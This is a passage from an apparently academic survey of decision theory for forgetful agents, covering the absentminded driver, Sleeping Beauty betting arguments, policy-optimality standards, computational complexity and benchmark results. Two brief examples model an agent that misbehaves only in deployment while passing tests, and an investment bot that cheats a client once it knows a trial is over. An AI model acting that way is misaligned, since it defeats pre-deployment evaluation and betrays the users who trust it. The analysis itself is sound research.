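Levati and colleagues also found signs that people did not reason as the recomputation assumes. Participants who guessed that they were at the second exit were more likely to leave, even when the computer had assigned the exits at random and their guesses could be no better than chance. With the driver's payoffs, they continued 59% of the time, compared with 75% for those who guessed the first exit. Another map paid 50 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 30 for driving past both. Leaving at the first exit is best on this map, both in the planning stage and after recomputation, and participants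 planned to continue only 2% of the time. In the action stage this rose to 23%. Someone who knew they were at the second exit would want to continue, and Levati and colleagues suggest that participants sometimes acted as if they did know. People who can't commit to a plan do tend to depart from it in the direction that Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis predicts, but at least some of them seem to be acting on a guess about where they are.

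## Bets offered to someone who may wake, or be copied, more than once

Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about which of their two rules for the driver's beliefs is right. But they used a different decision tree to show that an agent who follows the second rule, which makes the driver 2/3 confident of being at the first exit, will accept some bets that lose money on average. That tree has the same structure as what philosophers call the Sleeping Beauty problem.

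### One waking or two

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Nothing in the room shows what day it is. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

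The philosopher Adam Elga, who made the problem famous in 2000, answered 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. He also gave an argument that doesn't use frequencies. The two wakings after tails look the same to Beauty, so she should think them equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. Together these claims imply that the three possible wakings are equally probable.

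David Lewis answered 1/2. On Sunday Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2, and she already knew that she would wake up whatever happened, so waking up gives her no new information about the coin. Lewis assigned 1/2 to Monday after heads and 1/4 to each of the two wakings after tails. Awkwardly, if Beauty then learns that it is Monday and conditionalizes, her confidence in heads rises to 2/3, even if the researchers haven't tossed the coin yet. Double halfers avoid this by keeping heads at 1/2 before and after she learns the day, but they must give up ordinary conditionalization. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends Lewis's numbers, arguing that if the coin is still untossed on Monday, Beauty has information that she lacks in the original story.

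Copying creates the same problem without any drug. Suppose an operator tosses a coin and starts a program on one machine if it lands heads and on two identical machines if it lands tails. A running copy can't tell which machine it is on. If the copies' winnings and losses go into one account that they all care about, each copy is in Beauty's position.

Tewolde and colleagues give general versions of the two answers, which apply to any decision tree and any policy. In generalized thirding, the probability of being at a particular decision point h, given that the agent is in information set I, is

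P(the policy reaches h) / (expected number of visits to I).

For example, suppose an operator rolls a die and runs no copies of a program on a 1 or 2, one copy on a 3 or 4, and three copies on a 5 or 6. On average 4/3 copies run. Each of the four possible copies has a 1/3 chance of running, so a running copy assigns probability (1/3) / (4/3), or 1/4, to being any particular one of them. Three of the four run on a 5 or 6, so it assigns probability 3/4 to the die having landed on 5 or 6.

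Generalized double halving assigns probabilities to whole paths through the tree. A path that visits I at least once gets the probability

P(the policy leads to this path) / P(the policy reaches I at all),

and other paths get zero. With the same die, at least one copy runs two times out of three. A running copy gives one copy a probability of (1/3) / (2/3), or 1/2, and gives three copies the same. It has learned that the die didn't land on 1 or 2, but it gives no extra weight to the roll that produced more copies. If it then learns that it is the first copy to run, it applies the rule again and still gets 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein had stated both rules in 1997. Applied to the driver, thirding gives 3/5 and double halving gives 2/3.

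### The price at which Beauty should bet

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, someone offers the agent a bet at every waking. The bet pays $1.10 if chance made the move that leads to one waking (heads, in Beauty's terms) and loses $1 if chance made the move that leads to two (tails). A halfer values it at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, or 5 cents, and accepts. But she accepts at every waking, so she wins $1.10 after heads and loses $2 after tails, for an average loss of 45 cents. Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of" money pump, since she comes out ahead half the time.

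Now let the prize be x dollars instead of $1.10. Before the experiment, a policy of accepting at every waking has an expected value of x/2 − (1/2) × 2 dollars, so Beauty should adopt it if x is more than 2 and reject it if x is less. Her choice when she wakes depends on both her belief about the coin and what she assumes about the other waking.

Under causal decision theory, Beauty counts only what her act causes. The drug prevents her choice at one waking from affecting her choice at the other, so the other bet's result is the same whether she accepts or refuses now, and she counts a loss of $1 after tails. Under evidential decision theory, she also counts what her act indicates about her other acts. She has the same reasons at both wakings, so if she accepts now, she can expect to accept at the other waking too, and she counts a loss of $2 after tails.

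| | With causal theory | With evidential theory |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | x/2 − 1/2, so she accepts above $1 | x/2 − (1/2) × 2, so she accepts above $2 |
| Thirder | x/3 − 2/3, so she accepts above $2 | x/3 − (2/3) × 2, so she accepts above $4 |

Tails leads to two bets, so a loss after tails has to count double. A causal thirder doubles it by thinking tails twice as likely as heads, and an evidential halfer doubles it by counting both losses. Both accept exactly the bets that the best policy accepts. A causal halfer doesn't double the loss, so she accepts some bets that lose money on average. An evidential thirder doubles it in both ways, so she refuses some bets that make money on average. For example, she refuses a bet that pays $3 after heads and costs $1 at each waking after tails, though accepting it every time would earn 50 cents on average. She also takes the other side of that bet,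 which loses 50 cents on average.

The gap grows with the number of wakings. If Beauty wakes n times after tails, the four prices are $1 for a causal halfer, n dollars (the right price) for a causal thirder and for an evidential halfer, and n² dollars for an evidential thirder. With 100 wakings, an evidential thirder would turn down a prize of $9,000, although accepting at every waking would earn her $4,450 on average.

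So the bets test a belief and a decision theory together, and someone who rejects evidential theory can't use it to defend halfing. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* considers a bet that pays $60 after heads and loses $40 at each of the two wakings after tails. An evidential halfer counts both losses, values the bet at −$10, and refuses. But the post maintains that rational agents maximize causal utility, and a causal halfer counts only one loss, values the bet at $10, and accepts.

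### How the pairing was established

Piccione and Rubinstein's bet loses only on average. In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock described a set of bets that makes a halfer lose for certain. On Sunday the bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each waking he offers another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer considers all these bets fair, and a tiny bonus would lead her to accept them. After heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and after tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 either way.

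According to Conitzer (2015), *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out in 2008 that Hitchcock's Dutch book fails against a halfer who accepts evidential decision theory. She values the waking bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so she would reject it. Draper and Pust drew on an earlier observation by Frank Arntzenius that such a halfer would calculate her expected utility differently.

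Draper and Pust offered a different Dutch book, in which the bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering her the second bet. Suppose she is a halfer of Lewis's kind and takes Hitchcock's Sunday bet. Then, knowing that it is Monday, she is offered a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. Her confidence in heads is now 2/3, so she considers this bet fair and takes it, and she loses 5 in total whether the coin lands heads or tails. This works whichever decision theory she holds, because she is offered only one bet after she wakes, and causal and evidential theory agree about it. A double halfer still gives heads 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, so she refuses the second bet.

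Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argued that, in general, causal theorists should be thirders and evidential theorists should be halfers. Briggs also gave a Dutch book against evidential thirders. The Sunday bet wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. The waking bet loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails at each of the two wakings. An evidential thirder values the waking bet at (1/3) × (−20) + (2/3) × 10 = 0, so she accepts it if offered a small bonus. Before the bonus, the bets together lose her 5 whether the coin lands heads (15 − 20) or tails (−15 + 10).

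In a version of this work published in 2010, Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books in the Sleeping Beauty problem and some of its variants. Both accept a bet when the sum, over all the ways the world might be, of

(probability judged without counting wakings) × (number of wakings) × (gain per waking)

is positive. A causal thirder includes the number of wakings in her probability, while an evidential halfer includes it in her estimate of what she stands to gain. Conitzer points out that the proof assumes Beauty always has the same information when she wakes.

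Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended the pairing to all single-player decision trees in *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* Tewolde and colleagues report that Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that an agent who combines evidential theory with generalized double halving, and who has adopted an ex ante optimal policy, never finds a reason to depart from it at an information set. Any policy that passes this test also passes the test that Aumann and colleagues applied to the driver, which uses causal theory with generalized thirding. The two tests coincide if the tree has no absentmindedness.

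In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) gives a stronger result for causal decision theory in additive games, roughly games where the payoffs from separate decisions add up. In these games a thirder always maximizes her expected payout as judged in advance, while a halfer sometimes does not.

The condition on payoffs matters because changing the payoffs can make Beauty lose money on average even if her belief about the coin stays the same. Suppose the bookmaker charges her a single dollar after tails even if she accepts twice. A causal thirder who expects to accept at the other waking then sees nothing to lose by accepting now, so she will accept for any prize x. But accepting at every waking is worth x/2 − 1/2 dollars, so she loses money on average if the prize is below $1.

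### Whether it is fair to repeat the bet

A halfer may complain that these bets are rigged, because Beauty has to bet twice whenever she is going to lose. Zhang compares the experiment to a game that pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails. Over many plays, a third of the winnings come from heads, but this doesn't mean that the coin lands heads a third of the time. Zhang adds that a causal halfer who hears about Hitchcock's scheme should suspect a deception and avoid the loss by refusing to take part in the experiment.

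Losing money to a better-informed bookmaker doesn't show that a bettor is irrational, so Hitchcock required the bookmaker to know no more than Beauty does. The bookmaker could go to sleep when she does, take the same drug, and offer the bet whenever they wake. He then has to repeat the bet, because he can't tell Monday from Tuesday any better than she can. His offer gives Beauty no information, and she can still lose even if she knows his whole strategy in advance.

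The same requirement protects thirders. A thirder moves from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking without learning anything new about the coin, which looks like the sort of change that Lewis's Dutch book for conditionalization exploits. In Hitchcock's version, a bookmaker offers a bet on Sunday that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and another on Monday that wins 10 on tails and loses 20 on heads. A thirder considers both fair and loses 5 whichever way the coin lands. But the scheme works only if the bookmaker knows that it is Monday. If he offers the second bet at every waking, Beauty gains 5 after tails. If she knows that he offers it only on Mondays, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her confidence in heads then returns to 1/2, so she refuses the bet.

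The problem remains even if Beauty never has to bet twice. Suppose she answers at every waking, but after tails a machine picks one of her two answers at random and ignores the other. At most one bet now counts, so accepting every time is worth x/2 − 1/2, and she should accept any prize above $1. A causal halfer gives tails a probability of 1/2 and assumes that, after tails, this answer counts half the time. Her expected loss is 25 cents against an expected gain of x/2, so she accepts any prize above 50 cents, which is again too low. A causal thirder has an expected loss of (2/3) × (1/2) = 1/3 of a dollar against an expected gain of x/3, so she accepts above $1. An evidential halfer also accepts above $1, and an evidential thirder accepts only above $2. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer are again right, so the causal halfer's mistake doesn't come from having to bet twice.

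Zhang is right that a halfer need not accept even odds when tails leads to more bets than heads. But a causal halfer can't use this defence, because she leaves the other bet out of her calculation. Refusing to take part would protect her if the researchers allowed it. She could also stay and refuse the waking bets, since she loses money because she accepts them, and the Sunday bet alone would cost her nothing on average.

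Zhang concludes that Beauty should be a halfer and use evidential theory. One reason Zhang gives is that causal theory normally applies to things that have already happened, whereas on Monday Beauty's Tuesday choice is still to come. This isn't a strong reason, since the drug prevents the Monday choice from affecting the Tuesday one.

### Rooms that differ only in colour

Evidential halfers have a problem when Beauty's wakings differ in a way unrelated to the bet. In 2008 Michael Titelbaum described a version called Technicolor Beauty. A second coin determines whether Beauty sees a red paper on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, or the reverse. If the original coin lands heads, she sees only Monday's paper. The two coins give four equally likely combinations. If she sees red, she can rule out the combination in which the original coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. On the usual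 version of halfing, the other three remain equally likely, so her confidence in heads is 1/3. Her confidence is also 1/3 if she sees blue.

Briggs objects to halfing because irrelevant information can change a halfer's beliefs so much. Such information also changes how a halfer bets. Suppose someone again offers Beauty a bet at every waking that pays x on heads and loses $1 on tails. If she is an evidential halfer and sees red paper, she now gives tails a probability of 2/3. If she accepts on seeing red, she would presumably also accept on seeing blue, so she counts a loss of $2 on tails. She therefore accepts only if x is above $4, as an evidential thirder would, although the best policy is still to accept whenever x is above $2.

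Some halfers think the colour should leave Beauty's confidence in heads at 1/2. Conitzer therefore uses a similar example in which halfers and thirders should agree about the probabilities. Beauty now always wakes on both days, and again forgets the first waking. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

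Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, he offers one that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour. He offers nothing in a grey room.

| Monday's room | Tuesday's room | Bet before the experiment | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
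| White | Black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The first bet is worth 1 on average, so anyone would accept it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Each has a probability of 1/3, so she thinks it 2/3 likely that the second coin landed on "opposite". If she uses causal decision theory, the bet in front of her is worth (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2, and she refuses. If she uses evidential decision theory, she reasons that she would do the same in a black room, so the bet is worth (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4, and she accepts. By the same reasoning she accepts in a black room, so she loses 2 in total whatever happens.

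Accepting the waking bet in both colours is worth −3 on average as judged before the experiment. This policy looks attractive in a white room because seeing white rules out the case in which Beauty wakes in a black room and then a grey one, which is the only case where accepting in a black room loses money. She therefore still counts the gains from accepting in a black room but not the losses.

An evidential theorist could avoid the loss by treating her choice in a white room as evidence only about her choices in white rooms. Conitzer finds this hard to accept, because we expect someone who is kind to a person on their left to be kind to people on their right as well. We could also add a brain examination that shows Beauty that the colour of the room doesn't affect her decisions. She doesn't have to be certain that her choices match. With the numbers above, accepting in a white room is better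 whenever it raises the probability that she accepts in a black room by more than a third.

However, Tewolde and colleagues define evidential theory in this restricted way. An agent who considers a different action assumes that it would take that action throughout the current information set and keep to its original policy everywhere else. White and black rooms belong to different information sets, so such an agent refuses the waking bet. Oesterheld and Conitzer's general result is therefore about this restricted theory and does not cover an evidential theorist whose choices give information about merely similar situations.

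Conitzer also gives a version with two Beauties and no memory loss. One wakes if the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other wakes if she would have woken in a black room. Both may be awake at once, in separate rooms, and they can't communicate. Their bets go into a joint account, whose balance both want to maximize. If they reason alike and use evidential decision theory, they accept the same bets and lose 2 for certain.

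Conitzer is more hesitant to call the two Beauties irrational than the single Beauty. Rational agents can also do badly in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but unlike the prisoners, the two Beauties want the same thing. The bookmakers don't need extra information, since two of them could share an account and each accompany one Beauty. The argument applies to evidential decision theory only when an act is evidence about similar choices, whether the agent's own or someone else's.

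### What the bets reveal about belief

Dutch book arguments treat the odds at which someone will bet as a measure of their beliefs. This works for an agent that wakes once and makes a single bet. For Beauty, avoiding losses fixes the price of the repeated bet at $2, but not her confidence in heads. An observer who sees her accept the bet above $2 and refuse it below can't tell whether she is a causal thirder or an evidential halfer.

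If we had independent reasons to prefer one decision theory, the bets would favour one belief. Anyone already convinced by causal decision theory has a good argument for thirding, at least when payoffs are added together. Conitzer's Dutch book strengthens that position because it counts against unrestricted evidential decision theory. Yet in his paper on additive games, he concludes that even the thirder's advantage in those games does not necessarily settle what Beauty should believe. He warns that strange choices in such examples may have causes unrelated to the beliefs.

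If we judge Beauty's beliefs by how close they come to the truth, instead of by bets, we still have to decide how to count her wakings. Let c be her confidence in heads, and penalize her (1 − c)² at a waking after heads and c² at a waking after tails. If we add up the penalties from all her wakings, the expected total is (1/2)(1 − c)² + (1/2) × 2c², which is smallest at c = 1/3. If we average the penalties within each run of the experiment, the expected penalty is (1/2)(1 − c)² + (1/2)c², which is smallest at c = 1/2.

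Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, argues that the correct measure of expected accuracy supports 1/2. If only her beliefs on Monday mattered, Beauty would do best to wake up certain that it was Monday, but after tails she would be just as certain on Tuesday, and wrong. Schwarz therefore counts the accuracy of the new belief on every occasion when she will have it. He still agrees with thirders that her evidence on waking supports 1/3. In his view, an agent that is bound to lose information should sometimes hold beliefs that do not match its present evidence.

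Beauty can choose well without settling any of this, because she needs only the coin's known chance of 1/2 and the number of wakings to work out the best policy for the repeated bet. Armstrong (2011) proposes an anthropic decision theory for such problems, based on what agents believe about how their decisions are linked.

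## Policies that no single change improves but that are not the best

Beauty and the driver each have one decision rule to choose, so they can compare all their options at the start. An agent with hundreds of information sets can't do this, and a natural shortcut is to improve a policy one decision at a time. This works for an agent that remembers everything if it begins with the last decisions. An agent that forgets can get stuck with a poor policy because changing any one decision would make things worse.

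### Two choices that have to match

Piccione and Rubinstein gave an early example of a policy that no single change improves but that is not the best. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version, in which an agent goes left or right, forgets which, and then goes left or right again. The agent scores 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times, and 0 for going in different directions.

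An agent with perfect recall can solve this problem by working backward from the second choice. If it went right the first time, it should go right again, because 2 is more than 0. If it went left, it should go left again, because 1 is more than 0. The first choice is then between 2 and 1, so it goes right. This takes three comparisons, and no later one can overturn an earlier one.

The forgetful agent can't separate the comparisons, because the best move at each choice depends on the move at the other. "Always right" is the best policy, but suppose the agent's policy is "always left". At the first choice, it expects to go left later, so going right now would give it 0 instead of 1. At the second choice, it believes it went left earlier, so going right would also give it 0. It has to change both moves together to reach the better policy. Even if going right both times gave it a million, changing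 only one move would not improve on "always left".

This agent's preferences between outcomes satisfy all four axioms, and at each decision it takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it does elsewhere. Its policy is still dominated, because it gets 1 for certain when another policy would get 2 for certain. The agent loses this without a dealer or a series of trades. The first premise of the coherence argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only agents that don't maximize expected utility.

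An agent with perfect recall can also have a bad policy that no single change improves. Suppose it plans to go left first and then left again, whatever it did first. It has no reason to change its first move, because going right would lead to a mismatch. At the start, it also has no reason to change what it would do after going right, because it never gets there. Backward reasoning avoids this problem by settling every later decision first, including those the agent doesn't expect to reach. It can't help the forgetful agent, who reaches both of its decisions and still has no reason to change either one alone.

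### Policies as points on a polynomial

Let p be the probability of going right at the first choice and q the probability of going right at the second. The forgetful agent's expected utility is

2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

In any decision tree, a policy's expected utility is a polynomial in the probabilities that make up the policy. It is the sum, over all leaves, of the leaf's utility times the probability of each action and chance event on the path to it. With absentmindedness, a variable can appear more than once in a product, like the driver's p².

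Tewolde and colleagues (2023) work with a slightly larger tree. The agent chooses L, C or R. If it chooses L, it faces the same three options again and can't tell that this is the second time. Some paths then lead to a choice between X and Y, where the agent doesn't know how it got there. Only two paths pay anything: L, then R, then X pays 5, and R followed by Y pays 1. Writing l, r, x and y for the probabilities of the actions, the expected utility is

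5lrx + ry,

where l, r and the probability of C add up to 1, as do x and y.

Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan proved in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) that the translation also works in the other direction. Take the polynomial 3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1, with x and y between 0 and 1. The corresponding tree starts with a chance event that picks one of the four terms with equal probability. If it picks 3x², the agent makes two decisions, both in an information set named x, and gets 12 if it goes left both times and 0 otherwise. It goes left with probability x each time, so this branch contributes ¼ × 12x², or 3x², to the expected payoff. If chance picks 5xy, the agent makes one decision in set x and one in set y, and gets 20 if it goes left both times. The other two terms work the same way, with payoffs of −32 and −4.

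Choosing the best policy for a forgetful agent is the same problem as maximizing a polynomial whose variables are action probabilities, which must add up to 1 at each information set. With perfect recall, the polynomial belongs to a special class that is easy to maximize.

### Three standards for a good policy

The most demanding standard is ex ante optimality, or being a global maximum. A policy meets it if no other policy has higher expected utility.

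A policy meets a weaker standard, the one-set test, if the agent cannot do better by changing its action probabilities throughout one information set and nowhere else. This test is the restricted evidential reasoning from the Sleeping Beauty bets, combined with double halving. Equivalently, if a team had one member for each information set, no member could raise the team's payoff by changing only their own rule.

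The weakest standard, the slope test, measures only how fast expected utility changes as the agent makes an action slightly more probable. A policy passes if, at each information set, no action has a steeper slope than the actions the agent already uses there. Mathematicians call such policies Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points. Tewolde and colleagues proved that they are exactly the policies that a causal thirder has no reason to depart from. The proof uses the fact that an action's slope equals the expected number of visits to the information set times the value a causal thirder gives to taking that action once. The driver's slope of 4 − 6q was one such product.

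Every policy that meets one of these standards also meets the weaker ones, but the tree with the formula 5lrx + ry shows that the reverse is false.

| Policy | Expected utility | Passes slope test | Passes one-set test | Global maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C, then X | 0 | Yes | No | No |

An agent that follows "R, then Y" is in the same position as the one that always goes left. R is its best action if it plans to choose Y, and Y is best if it chooses R, so it has to change both choices at once to get 1.25.

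The agent that chooses C gets nothing, but a causal thirder still sees no reason to change. To win 5, the agent would need to choose L the first time and R the second, and it can't do both by changing one action on one occasion. Moving a small probability ε from C, half to L and half to R, raises expected utility by 5 × (ε/2)², which is 0.000125 when ε is 1%. Because the gain is proportional to ε², the slope at C is zero. An evidential reasoner who considers changing the rule at both visits takes the whole gain into account.

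Without absentmindedness, the one-set test and the slope test agree, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities at any one information set. If the agent has only one information set, passing the one-set test is the same as having the best policy. The agent that always goes left has two information sets and no absentmindedness, and it passes both tests but gets only half of what it could.

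### How hard it is to find each kind of policy

Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard. If an algorithm could do it in time that grows no faster than some power of the size of the tree, every problem in NP would have a similarly fast algorithm. NP includes many scheduling and logic problems for which no such algorithm is known.

Tewolde and colleagues prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a decision tree. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. In the tree, chance picks a clause, and the agent then gives a truth value for each of its three variables in turn. The agent gets a payoff of 1 if its answers satisfy the clause and 0 if not. When it gives a value for A, it can't tell which clause chance picked or what it has already answered, so it must follow the same rule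 for A in every clause. The agent can guarantee a payoff of 1 only if the puzzle has a solution.

The problem would be trivial for an agent that remembered the clause, since it could answer each clause separately, but the forgetful agent needs one set of answers that works for every clause. This tree has no absentmindedness, but absentmindedness alone can also make the problem hard, even with a single information set.

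Even approximating the best payoff is hard. With utilities scaled to run from 0 to 1, and for any fixed margin below 1/8, it is NP-hard to distinguish trees in which some policy reaches a target payoff from trees in which every policy falls short by that margin. With absentmindedness, the best policy may require irrational probabilities. Gimbert and colleagues proved that deciding exactly whether some policy has a non-negative payoff is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers.

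Policies that pass the slope test are easier to find. Finding one to very high precision is CLS-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems in the class CLS (continuous local search). In these problems, small improving steps always lead to a solution eventually, but the number of steps may be enormous. The problem can't be NP-hard unless the classes NP and co-NP are the same, and most researchers believe they are different. Gradient methods can find a rough solution fast.

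The one-set test lies in between. If no information set has more than a fixed number of actions, a fast algorithm can find a policy that roughly passes. Without that limit, finding even a roughly passing policy is hard, because with absentmindedness, checking a single information set may mean maximizing a complicated polynomial, whereas the slope test only requires an agent to compare its actions one by one.

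These are worst-case results, and many trees are easy to solve. But they explain how an agent could quickly confirm that it has no reason to change any action, yet be unable to find its best policy. In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues asked whether the easier computation supports the causal standard, at least for some purposes. The easier computation is a reason to expect that agents and their designers will end up with policies that meet this standard, but not a reason to think those policies are good, since "C, then X" is one of them.

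### Forgetting that keeps the problem easy

The best policy is easy to compute if the agent forgets only its own past actions and nothing it has learned about chance events, a condition game theorists call A-loss recall. The agent that goes left or right twice has A-loss recall, so a fast algorithm is sure to find "always right". The algorithm efficiently compares whole policies instead of improving one move at a time.

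Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) extended the easy class by changing the order of moves. In one of their games, Alice and Bob form a team and someone rolls a die. Alice learns only which pair of numbers the result belongs to, and Bob learns nothing. Each picks heads or tails, and they win if their picks match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. If we treat the team as one forgetful player who moves first as Alice and then as Bob, the player learns something about the die and then forgets it, so it doesn't have A-loss recall. But Bob sees nothing, so he can pick first without changing the game. The player then forgets only its own action, Bob's pick, and the fast algorithm applies.

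An algorithm can check quickly whether reordering will help in this way. Gimbert and colleagues also proved that any tree without absentmindedness has an equivalent tree with A-loss recall. The new tree may be exponentially larger, so the conversion doesn't always save time.

### What algorithms find in practice

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first benchmark for such problems, with 61 decision trees of 86 to about 23 million nodes. Some trees are random. Others resemble the game Battleship, played by an agent that remembers its hits but must forget its misses, as a medical system might have to forget patients who turned out to be unsuitable donors. In the rest, people test an agent in simulation before deploying it.

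In one small example of this last kind, there are up to two tests before deployment, and the agent can't tell a test from real use. Suppose that each possible test takes place with probability 4/5, and that otherwise the agent goes straight into use. If it misbehaves in a test, it gets 0. In real use it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g each time, its expected utility is

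(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The first factor is the probability that it reaches real use, and the second is its average payoff there.

Always misbehaving is worth 2. For an agent with this policy, behaving well once would be worth only 1.8, because the agent would probably face a second test and fail it. Always misbehaving therefore passes the slope test. But the best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43. A method that starts with g below 0.02 and follows the slope in small steps will never reach that policy.

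The benchmark compared Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, with seven methods that use only slopes. Gurobi stops only when it has proved that its answer is within a tiny tolerance of the best. One of the seven, gradient descent, moves the policy a small step in the direction that improves it fastest. Two others, optimistic gradient descent and AMSGrad, adjust these steps based on earlier ones.

At each information set, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current policy. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. The variant RM⁺ resets negative totals to zero after every step, and predictive versions also use the latest slopes as a guess about the next ones.

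| Method | Share of problems where it converged | Share where it matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi (exact) | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 70% |
| RM⁺ | 90% | 70% |
| Predictive regret matching | 79% | 74% |
| Predictive RM⁺ | 80% | 70% |

Most runs had a four-hour limit. Gurobi did not finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes or on other problems with more than about 20,000. On a simulation problem with 4 million nodes, RM⁺ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45 minutes. On a random problem with 13 million nodes, RM⁺ took under 18 minutes, while gradient descent hadn't converged after four hours. AMSGrad converged most often, but Tewolde and colleagues chose the best of 27 settings for it on each problem, whereas regret matching has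 no settings to tune.

A method has converged here when its policy passes the slope test almost exactly. The slope methods also reached the global maximum on many problems, but not on all of them. On a random problem with 24,000 nodes, gradient descent, AMSGrad and regret matching all converged to policies typically worth between 0.66 and 0.68, although Gurobi had found one worth 0.72 before it ran out of time. As the theory allows, these policies had no slope leading upward even though a better policy existed.

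The shortfall can be much larger. In one family of problems in the 2026 paper, the agent chooses a single probability z, and expected utility is (zᵏ − ε)²/ε. With ε = 0.01 and k = 100, setting z to 1 gives about 98, but from any starting point below about 0.955, expected utility rises as z falls towards 0. About 95% of random starts therefore end at a policy with an expected utility of 0.01, with both gradient descent and regret matching. Tewolde and colleagues designed this family to be difficult, and it involves extreme absentmindedness, so a shortfall this large may not be typical.

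### What restoring memory is worth

An agent that finds its best policy may still do worse than it would with a better memory. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) defines the value of recall as the best expected utility the agent could achieve if it remembered everything it once knew, divided by the best it can achieve now. In one of the paper's game trees, the forgetful agent gets 2/3 and an agent with perfect recall gets 3/2, so the value of recall is 2.25. The agent would get 2 if it could also see a chance event that was hidden from it all along, but the value of recall excludes this extra 1/2 because the agent never knew the event's outcome.

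A driver who could count exits would get 4 instead of 4/3, so the value of recall is 3. In general, this value has no upper limit. Suppose an agent wins 1 if it chooses left five times and then right five times, but gets nothing if it makes a mistake. If it forgets every choice, its best policy is to toss a fair coin each time, which wins with probability 1/1,024. With memory it would always win, so the value of recall is 1,024. For n choices, split evenly in the same way, the value is 2ⁿ.

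Chance events can have a similar effect without absentmindedness. Suppose the agent sees one of n symbols, picked at random, and has to name it twice but forgets it after the first time. It would always win if it remembered the symbol, but because it forgets, it wins only one time in n.

Berker and colleagues prove that absentmindedness and chance events are the only two sources of this loss, and they give a limit for each. For absentmindedness, the limit depends on how often the agent could reach a good outcome by following one randomized rule at every visit. To get home, the driver has to continue once and then exit. A driver who tosses a coin at each exit gets home a quarter of the time, so the value of recall can't exceed 4.

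If a tree has neither absentmindedness nor chance events, restoring the agent's memory does not raise the value of its best policy. For the agent that always goes left, the best policy is "always right", which is worth 2 whether or not the agent remembers its first move. The agent loses 1 by following the wrong policy. Memory could still help it find the right one through backward reasoning.

Often an agent can store only a little more than it does now. Choosing the most valuable additions is NP-hard, even for someone who could look up the value of the best policy for any tree. A partial improvement in memory can also create new stable but bad policies. In one of the trees, the forgetful agent has only one stable policy, which is also the best. Once it can tell some of its situations apart, a worse policy becomes stable too, even under a stricter version of the one-set test that rules out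 foolish plans for situations the agent doesn't expect to reach.

Other people's reactions can make even a perfect memory harmful. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment bot that offers Alice a free trial before she hands over her money. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it has reason to behave honestly, because cheating during the trial would end the relationship for little gain. Alice can trust it, and both profit. If the bot remembers the trial, it will behave well until it has the money and then keep it. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, so both are worse off than if the bot had forgotten the trial.

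## Copies that share a goal and copies that each want things for themselves

Several copies of a program can count as one forgetful player only if they all pursue the same result, which depends on how their goal is worded. Copies with the goal "Maximize the balance of account 4471" all pursue the same result. If each copy has its own account, the goal "Maximize the balance of my account" gives each one a different result to pursue, because "my" refers to whichever copy has the goal. This kind of preference is called indexical.

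Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, discusses indexical preferences in *Where do selfish values come from?*. A commenter there compares them to a file offset, a number that gives the position of data on a computer. The same number points to different data on another computer. Similarly, copying a program with an indexical goal produces two programs with identical code but different goals.

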